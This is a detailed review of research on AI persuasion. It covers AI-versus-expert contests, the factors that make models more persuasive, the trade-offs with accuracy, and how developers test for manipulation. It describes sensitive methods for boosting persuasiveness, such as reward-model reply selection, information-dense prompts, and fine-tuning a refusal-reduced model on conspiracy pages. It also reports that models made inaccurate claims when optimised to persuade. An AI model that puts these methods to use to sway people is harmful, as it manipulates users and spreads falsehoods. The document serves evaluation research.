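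The choice of outcome matters for a similar reason. Quiz answers are easy to change because few people care whether a trivia fact is true, whereas many have held their views on gun control for years. When a topic is one on which people barely change their minds, good and poor persuaders will have similar measured effects. The vaccination study used ratings of how effective a message seems, which may not track persuasion at all.

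Some of the conflict between findings comes from the units used to report them. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, a model that moves people 6 points further than a human does has an effect size (g) of 0.2. A political campaign would consider 6 points a large gain, but an effect size of 0.2 is "small" by the usual rule of thumb.

No study has isolated any of these explanations, which would require comparing old and new models, in both single messages and conversations, against the same human persuaders. The pooled finding of a draw therefore fairly summarizes a mixed set of studies up to early 2025, but it is a poor guide to how a current model would do in conversation with a typical person. Contests on equal terms are more relevant to that question. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 132 members of the British public as persuaders and found them much less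 persuasive than the AI.

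## Are models more persuasive than expert persuaders?

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers, as well as the 132 lay persuaders, who were the weakest group. The AI was more persuasive than every group. The four preregistered experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The researchers posted the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November, when they changed the donation figures, added a follow-up survey and narrowed the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

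### The task

In the first three experiments, persuadees gave their opinion of one of ten British policy proposals, each of which mentioned a drawback. One proposal was that the UK should return historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles even if its museums lose exhibits and tourism income. Others concerned the monarchy, assisted suicide, the state pension age and a social media ban for under-16s. Each persuadee answered three questions about the proposal on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers.

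Software randomly assigned each persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral control chat, and nobody told them which they had. The two sides alternated for two to ten turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the software blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply.

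The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All had instructions to persuade by providing information, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found in 2025 that this worked best, while the human persuaders had to rely on their own judgement.

### Five groups of human persuaders

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
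|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | As above, plus 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |
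| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The random lay people were a representative British sample from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The most persuasive tenth of them earned an extra £10, the same bonus as in an earlier experiment with crowd workers.

Hackenburg and colleagues held a tournament to find better persuaders in the same population, an idea borrowed from forecasting, where contests have identified "superforecasters" who keep outperforming their peers. Over three weeks and four elimination rounds, 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of persuadees, and roughly the top tenth qualified for the main experiment. These winners moved persuadees 2.5 points further than the random lay people did. The winners also had more practice and better pay, so talent may not explain all of that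 gain.

The main experiment paid tournament winners substantial sums. The best four received £1,000, £750, £500 and £250, and every winner also earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus was £15 multiplied by the winner's persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. The average bonus was about £8.

The debaters had the same prizes and bonuses. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They had competed for nearly nine years on average. They also voted on which proposals to argue for, and the other human groups had to use their choices. Even so, the AI moved persuadees about one and a half times as far as the debaters.

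The canvassers worked for a British firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. They competed for the same top prizes but did not receive the bonus per conversation. Their effect of 6.9 percentage points was close to that of the tournament winners and lower than that of the debaters, so their canvassing experience does not seem to have helped them much in a typed policy debate.

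### Coaching by the AI that won

The debaters might have lost because they didn't know how the AI argued. People have improved at board games after exposure to machines that play better than any human, so Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 returned. During two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that let them chat with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them their old conversations, how far each persuadee had moved, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a conversation.

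This was the first feedback on persuasiveness that any of the human persuaders had received. The debaters' earlier practice had only familiarised them with the software and the kind of people they would meet, and the tournament players had learned only whether they advanced.

After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims that somebody could check. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have made no difference. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 pp. The right comparison is with its lead over the uncoached debaters in the first experiment alone, which was 6.0 pp. (The 4.6 pp in the table uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

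Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans does not appear to close the gap. This is a reasonable conclusion to draw from an eight-hour course, but debaters who have spent years building habits suited to a lecture hall might need more time to change them.

### Did any individual beat the AI?

A group average could hide a few people who were better than the AI, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates, because coached debaters had one from before coaching and one from after. None exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 pp in those experiments. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater. The researchers also used the spread within each group to predict the chance that a new persuader of the same kind would beat the AI. That chance was below 0.1% for every group.

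OpenAI's percentile cannot support this kind of claim because it ranks single replies by graders' opinions, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuaders' average effects on the beliefs of the people they were trying to persuade. If individual conversations vary by 20 points, pairing the AI's conversations with the debaters' at random would give the AI a score of only about 56.

The finding about the 318 estimates is weaker than it sounds. In the first experiment, the debaters held about 18 conversations each and the random lay people only about eight, which is too few to measure one person accurately. The researchers' statistical model allows for this by pulling each person's result towards the group average, more strongly when the data are noisy and when the members of the group seem similar.

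Suppose that a debater moves her 18 persuadees by 15 points on average, which would beat the AI. Suppose also that single conversations vary by 20 points, as before, and that debaters' true averages vary by 0.7 points, which is the researchers' pooled estimate for human persuaders. Her own result then gets a weight of

0.7² / (0.7² + 20²/18) = 0.02,

and her estimated effect is

8.3 + 0.02 × (15 − 8.3) = 8.4 pp.

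This correction is sensible if she was merely lucky, as most people with such a result would be, but it would hide her ability if she was exceptionally skilled. Without the correction, a human was ahead of the AI by a statistically significant margin, at the usual threshold, in three of the 318 cases. If every human had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed that threshold by luck. So people who can beat the AI at this task must be rare, but the experiments could easily have missed one or two. The prediction of less than 0.1% has a similar weakness because it assumes that ability follows a bell curve within each group.

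The AI's lead was more consistent across topics and audiences. The AI was ahead on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 pp. Its lead was statistically significant in 46 of 49 overlapping subgroups of persuadees, defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal (8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, 3.7 pp at the 75th). This is partly because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

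### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues included a restricted AI in the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply, and its messages were meant to average 51 words.

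The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed word limits only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore corrected the requested length every day, using the formula

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned data already collected. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words halfway through, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

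When the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, the unrestricted AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive than the restricted one. Because the researchers randomly assigned persuadees to the two versions, this is good evidence that long, fast replies caused the AI's advantage over the debaters. It doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because both changed together.

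When restricted to human length and speed, the AI matched international debaters who had prepared for about 16 hours and practised for seven. Random lay people had about half as much effect as those debaters, so a model with these restrictions would probably still beat most people.

Some of the humans' slowness came from the software, which didn't let them paste in prepared answers or start typing while the other person was still writing, as a campaign worker could in an ordinary chat. The researchers acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed them. A faster human would presumably have lost by less, but would have had to write more than three words a second to produce 294 words in 95 seconds.

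### Are facts the reason?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's long replies worked because they contained more facts. They used an automated system to identify every checkable claim and search the web for evidence about it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. The debaters made far fewer. Coaching increased their count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five.

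Persuadees' ratings of their chat partners also fit this explanation. When the AI had to be brief and slow, its ratings for making strong arguments and for teaching the persuadee something each fell by nearly 12 points, while its ratings for making the persuadee feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by only six or seven. Persuadees rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human.

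Differences in the (log) number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across the human groups and the versions of the AI. The researchers also analysed individual conversations. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found that the remaining difference between AI and humans was only about one point and could have been due to chance.

This evidence is partly correlational, because the experiment randomly varied the length and speed of replies but not the number of claims. A shorter reply has room for fewer facts, examples and answers to objections, and the loss of any of these could explain why it persuades less. The 89% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because among humans it comes from only four groups, which differed in training, pay and practice as well as in how many facts they used. In individual conversations, persuasion could even increase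 the number of facts, since a persuadee who is becoming interested may ask more questions.

The tie in the second experiment also doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made fewer than five, yet they were equally persuasive. Either the debaters chose better facts, or they made up for having fewer in some other way. A more decisive experiment would fix the length of the replies and randomly vary the number of facts.

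The researchers released their data and code but only 24 example transcripts, so outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the rest because they often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with their results could help someone train a more persuasive model.

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds the result reassuring. He argues that if persuasion requires evidence, reality limits what anyone can be persuaded of (quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, 2026). But the researchers counted checkable claims whether or not they were true, so the result doesn't show that false claims are less persuasive.

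### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for donations instead of agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers chose that charity because the firm's canvassers knew it best. Eighteen canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, again for £140 an hour and the chance of a prize.

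Claude had instructions to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves. These instructions differed from the general information strategy of the policy conversations because, in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, conversations dense with information had been less effective at getting people to act. After about ten minutes of conversation, each persuadee could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

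Persuadees who talked to Claude gave 14.7 pp more of their bonus than those who talked to a canvasser, or 14.7 pence more per person. The June version of the paper reported a lead of 10.8 pp, which is the figure in early accounts such as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter that described the paper's results as "definitive". The claim that AI was "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers also comes from the June version, in which Claude raised donations by 17.2 pp over the control group and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pp. This ratio was very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers extended down to zero.

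According to the June analysis, Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and received larger donations from those who gave. The people being persuaded also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in a questionnaire, such as helping them plan how to donate or making them feel they would regret not donating. Claude's instructions covered only one of the seven. These ratings have the same weakness as any measure of perceived persuasiveness, and people who have just given money may rate the whole conversation more highly.

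In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that the AI won but argues that Hackenburg and colleagues overstate the donation result, because only fractions of a pound were at stake. This is a good objection about the size of the effect, since AppcoUK's earlier donors had given about £36 each on average, while the persuadees were deciding what to do with a pound they had received for taking part. The stakes were equally small for both sides, so they alone do not explain why the canvassers lost. But if canvassers are especially skilled at getting strangers to commit to larger sums, a contest over such small sums would not show it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donations low-stakes and say that results may differ for large or recurring gifts.

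### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey, about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. The AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. If they faded at the same rate, the debaters' 8.3 pp would have shrunk to about 1.2 pp, and the AI's lead over them to 0.7 pp, which is hard to detect even with thousands of participants.

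Four and a half months after their conversation, the persuadees from the donation experiment received another £1 and again chose how much to give. This time the researchers detected no effect on donations.

The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. The follow-up also measured only the lasting effect of a single conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of this repetition as a question for future research.

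### Objections to the contest

Hackenburg and colleagues checked several ways the comparison might have been unfair. Persuadees waited longer for a human partner, but the wait did not change the AI's lead. The human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but they did not become less effective over time. In the first two experiments, persuadees who met a human were slightly more likely to drop out before giving their final opinion. The researchers recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about those who dropped out, and the AI was still ahead.

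A harder problem is that the experts were working in an unfamiliar medium. Competitive debaters make speeches, and canvassers usually talk to people face to face, where they can use their voice and react to facial expressions. They can't use much of that skill when typing to an anonymous stranger. The debaters had some practice in the new format, but the canvassers had none before their first experiment. The contest therefore shows that the AI is better than these experts at persuading people by text chat, which is the AI's usual medium.

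The AI would also lose much of its speed advantage in a spoken conversation, since 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud. In OpenAI's 2024 study, spoken conversations with GPT-4o, now an old model, had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that voice or video would change the result much, because political videos are only slightly more persuasive than the same message in text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither finding comes from a contest between a human and an AI, so the question is open.

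The persuaders and persuadees were also strangers, whereas people often discuss politics with a friend, a colleague or a priest, whose opinion counts because they know the person. The researchers accept that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already trusts. The topics were also limited to ten British policy questions, which the debaters had picked as good ones to argue about. Presenting 37 facts might have a different effect on a voter's loyalty to a party or a belief tied to religion.

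Finally, the persuadees were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers excluded those who failed an engagement check. Stafford points out, in the commentary quoted by Techdirt, that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion. Simon similarly argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening. The experiments removed that obstacle for both humans and AI, so the results don't reflect any advantage a good canvasser may have over a chatbot in getting a stranger to stop and talk.

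Two critics doubt that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the real world. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that leading models beat the best available humans in experiments, but argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them. Linch calls the experimental set-ups "quite contrived" and guesses that AI is currently between the median person and the median professional in persuasiveness.

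Their view conflicts less with the experiments than it first appears to. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and influencing whole populations, and gives more weight to a general impression of real-world effects than to experiments. A model could be mediocre at most of those things and still win a 14-minute argument by text. If few people ever have such a conversation with an AI that is trying to change their mind, even a very persuasive one would have little visible effect. The lack of visible effects is therefore weak evidence about who would win the argument. The experiments also provide little evidence about how often such arguments happen.

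## What makes a model persuasive, and does accuracy suffer?

The information strategy the AI used against the debaters came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared possible causes of a model's persuasiveness. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 British political issues. A total of 42,357 different people took part, some more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977.

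For each conversation, software randomly chose the model, its persuasion strategy and whether the model received personal information about the persuadee. In the second and third experiments, it also randomly chose whether the model had help designed to make it more persuasive, so the researchers could estimate each factor's effect separately.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | 95% interval |
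|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 pp | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 pp | 1.9 to 2.8 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 pp | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 pp | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Instructions to use information, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 pp | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Personal information | 0.4 pp | 0.2 to 0.6 |
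| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 pp | 1.5 to 4.4 |

### Model size

Commercial developers train their models in different and mostly secret ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave the same general conversation training to a set of open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), shifted people's opinions by 1.2 percentage points (pp). The largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, shifted them by 8.7 pp. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 pp.

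Among commercial models, there was no clear relationship between the computing power used in training and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 percentage points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both probably took far more computing power to train. It was also much more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues put the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o at 3.5 pp and attribute it to post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. They note that the gap exceeds the 3.2 pp their curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. But the 3.5 pp includes conversations in which a reward model helped to choose the replies. Without those, the gap was 3.15 pp, about the same as the prediction, which could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.3 pp. The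 attribution to post-training also depends on the two versions being the same size, and OpenAI has not disclosed their sizes. Even so, an update can evidently change a commercial model's persuasiveness a great deal without changing its name.

An earlier experiment had suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single messages on political issues from 24 language models with 25,982 American participants, including a control group that read no message. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side.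 After adjusting for this, the researchers found no significant effect of size. The best models already had perfect scores on these basic requirements, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon.

The 2024 paper stresses diminishing returns and the 2025 paper stresses reliable gains, but both describe the same kind of curve. Each multiplication of size adds roughly the same number of points, so every extra point costs more than the last. In the 2024 study, the gain was 1.26 pp per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or

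1.26 × ln(10) = 2.9 pp

for ten times as many parameters. That is no flatter than the curve for conversations, although parameters and computing power are different measures of size. The 2024 study did not train any model specifically to persuade, and for that reason the researchers described their results as a possible lower bound.

### How a reward model picks the reply

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The examples were 9,270 conversations that had moved people further than their starting opinions, the issue and their demographics would predict. The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that scores possible replies:

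1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with the participants' opinions before and after.
2. They cut each conversation off at different points and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each fragment, how persuaded the person would be at the end.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

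Suppose Ruth, the mild opponent of free bus travel, objects to the cost. One candidate reply might cite figures from a city that has tried the policy, and another might tell the story of a student who can't afford the fare. Ruth sees only the reply with the higher score.

Imitation made no measurable difference, but the reward model raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from 5.9 to 9.0 pp. The paper's statement that post-training can increase persuasiveness by as much as 51% comes from this result. The gain was 28% for the 405-billion-parameter version and averaged less than 1 pp for commercial models. The researchers suspect that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think the reward model could do better if the candidate replies followed different persuasion strategies instead of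 the same one.

With the reward model, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg describes this as evidence that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to match huge proprietary ones. That slightly overstates the finding, because fine-tuning alone raised the small model's persuasive effect only from 5.9 to 6.7 pp. Most of the improvement came from the reward model, a version of a large proprietary model trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured opinions, so someone with only a laptop and the small model could not reproduce the result.

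### A study of training in stages

Imitation did seem to help in a study from October 2026. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it in three stages, using

- web pages promoting conspiracy theories, to overcome its remaining refusals;
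- arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion test;
- pairs of those arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers much more than the other (a method called preference optimisation).

The researchers then randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of the three stages, texts by GPT-4, or neutral texts. Everyone read texts on ten political and social issues and rated each issue before and after reading. All the AI texts were tailored to the reader's profile.

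Training on persuasive arguments increased the average shift from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of d = 0.30. Preference optimisation added almost nothing (d = 0.03), perhaps because it reused the same arguments. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than the neutral ones.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the *Science* result. The Llama models in that study could already hold a sensible conversation before they learned from successful examples. Dalmiere and colleagues' comparison model had just been learning to write conspiracy web pages, so the second stage may simply have taught it to write an argument. The GPT-4 result is odd because GPT-4 Turbo's messages were clearly persuasive in the 2024 experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and they measured opinions only immediately after reading. The *Science* study is the better guide to whether imitation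 helps an already competent model.

### Instructions and personal data

Changing a model's instructions requires no training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a basic prompt, which told the model to be as persuasive as possible, with seven strategies from research on political persuasion.

| Strategy | Effect compared with the basic prompt | Checkable claims per conversation (third experiment) |
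|---|---|---|
| Information: present new facts and evidence | +2.3 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixed: choose freely among all the strategies | +1.4 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 pp | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 pp | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 pp | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.8 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first, argue later | −1.5 pp | 2.4 |
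| Basic prompt | – | 4.3 |

The information prompt had an effect of 10.6 percentage points, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.3. The weak results for listening and moral appeals apply only to how these models used them. Both strategies may work better when humans use them, particularly if people doubt that a machine can empathise.

Prompts that led to more factual claims generally persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 pp. The norms prompt was an exception: in the third experiment it led to nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was 0.9 pp less persuasive. Being told what other people think is apparently less convincing than learning about the policy. Participants also rated how much they had learned, and across the eight prompts these ratings correlated with persuasion at least as strongly as the number of claims did (0.90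 compared with 0.77, though both estimates are imprecise). This suggests that the content of the claims matters as well as their number, which would also help explain how the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with far fewer claims.

Personal data helped only a little. The researchers tried putting it in the model's prompt, including it in the training examples and giving it to the reward model, but no method added more than one point. The fullest version included the person's opinion and reasons, and nine other details such as age, party and trust in AI. The estimated effect of personal data is much more precise here than in Salvi and colleagues' corrected result, which was consistent with no effect. However, the experiment measured only the benefit of having the data in advance. A model without a profile can still learn a good deal from what the person writes, so adapting to the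 individual may still be useful.

### One month later

Conversation was among the most powerful factors on the day, but its advantage over a written message had nearly disappeared a month later.

| GPT-4o, first experiment | Immediately | After one month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp | 36% |
| 200-word message | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 50% |

Participants in the first experiment also had a second conversation on a different issue, and 42% of its effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues call these results evidence of durable change, which is fair for both formats. But by then the lead of conversation over the message had shrunk from 2.9 pp to 0.2 pp, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a remaining lead of about a point. Still, the long-run gain from replacing a good leaflet with a chatbot is clearly smaller than the immediate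 gain.

### Arguing back

Part of a chatbot's influence may come from how people behave towards it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

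Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, many participants thought an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in its code. They therefore defended their own views less, which left them more open to the other side.

Salvi and colleagues' debates fit this explanation, since participants who believed their opponent was an AI changed their opinions more, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. But the researchers did not randomly assign those beliefs, and people who had just lost an argument may have been more inclined to think their opponent was a machine. A study reported in Dolan's (2025) *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* is evidence against a general effect, because conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs equally whether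 people thought their partner was a machine or a person. The label may matter more for a question of taste, such as when to exercise, than for one that depends on evidence. Evaluators should record what persuadees believed about their partner, because a test that hides the AI's identity may not predict the effect of a product that everyone knows is a chatbot.

### The cost in accuracy

To check the models' facts, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). All of those messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models,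 so the automated checker's reliability on the other models is less certain.

Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but the cost varied widely.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 pp | −12.5 points |
| Information prompt, GPT-4.5 | +5.0 pp | −10 points |
| Information prompt, Grok-3 | +2.8 pp | −28 points |
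| Information prompt, GPT-4o (August 2024) | +1.9 pp | −5 points |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 pp | −2 points |
| Training on successful conversations, Llama models | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +5 points |
| Ten times the computing power, same chat training | +1.8 pp | +5 points |

The rows for the information prompt come from the third experiment and compare it with the average of the other prompts. They don't include the most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It also became less accurate when told to use information, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other prompts.

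The last row of the table shows that persuasiveness doesn't always come at the expense of truth. When post-training was the same, larger models were more persuasive and more accurate. But among commercial models, newer and larger ones were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, 83% of claims by the older GPT-3.5 were accurate, compared with 70% for GPT-4.5.

### Do false claims persuade?

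Two explanations could account for the falling accuracy. False claims might be more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent exactly the statistic it needs. Or a model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes might run out of good ones and start making mistakes. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own account of the study, suggests the second explanation but leaves the question open.

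Hackenburg and colleagues tested the first explanation by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. The model was 0.7 percentage points less persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 points. Both groups of participants therefore received nearly the same mix of true and false claims, so the test had little power to detect an advantage from false ones.

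The researchers also compared all the combinations of model, prompt and training, adjusting for the total number of claims. In none of the experiments did inaccurate claims go with extra persuasion. In the third, every additional accurate claim went with a gain of 0.31 pp and every additional inaccurate one with a gain of

0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01 pp.

Other differences between the models could have influenced this correlation. But it agrees with the result of the deception test, and together they suggest that the errors are more likely a by-product of volume than the reason the models are persuasive.

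To estimate the combined effect of all these factors, the researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained about 22.5 claims each, of which 30% (roughly seven) were inaccurate, whereas the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (roughly one) were inaccurate.

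### What a default prompt misses

A persuasion score measures a model together with its instructions and any additional software. The basic prompt in the *Science* study asked for maximum persuasion, yet it produced about half the effect of the best combinations. An evaluator who tested only that prompt would have underestimated what a determined user could achieve. Anthropic's averages over four prompts also underestimate this, though to a lesser degree.

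A model can be made more persuasive this way even if its weights are secret. Hackenburg and colleagues could not retrain Grok-3, but they could still collect several of its replies and use a reward model to choose among them. An outsider's main obstacle is getting the data, since few people have thousands of conversations labelled with the participants' opinions before and after, though changing the prompt is easier and requires no data.

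Evaluators can get closer to the worst case by trying several strategies and selecting among multiple replies. They should choose the best combination on one group of persuadees and measure its effect on another, because part of the winner's lead in any comparison is due to luck. The *Science* study's estimate of 15.9 percentage points followed this principle, using predictions from one part of the data to select conversations in another. Evaluators also need to repeat the test after major updates, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

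Reporting accuracy next to the persuasion score would show differences between models that the score doesn't measure. In the third experiment, Grok-3 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, at 9.1 and 8.6 percentage points, but 89% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 69% of Grok-3's.

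## How do developers test for harmful manipulation?

A persuasion score doesn't measure the persuader's methods or the accuracy of the claims. Suppose one model tells Ruth what free bus travel cost another city, while a second tells her that only selfish people oppose it. If both move her from 40 to 52, they get the same score, even though the second did it by making her feel guilty. A model that tries to frighten every user but convinces none would score zero. The score also doesn't reflect whether the change of mind harms anyone.

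Evaluators who want to know about manipulation therefore have to measure something else. Four kinds of test are in use.

| Test | Target of the attempt | What the evaluators count |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with people (Google DeepMind) | Paid participants | Changes in belief and behaviour, and manipulative tactics |
| Games between models (OpenAI) | Another language model | Payments or codewords obtained |
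| Willingness tests (FAR.AI) | A simulated user | Attempts to argue for harmful acts |
| Simulated campaigns (Anthropic) | An imaginary public | Help with a covert influence operation |

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Google DeepMind's framework is built on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new level covers models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially". The change must occur during people's interactions with the model, in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and must be reasonably expected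 to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps this definition and explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. If a model reaches the level, the company has to prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get internal approval before releasing the model.

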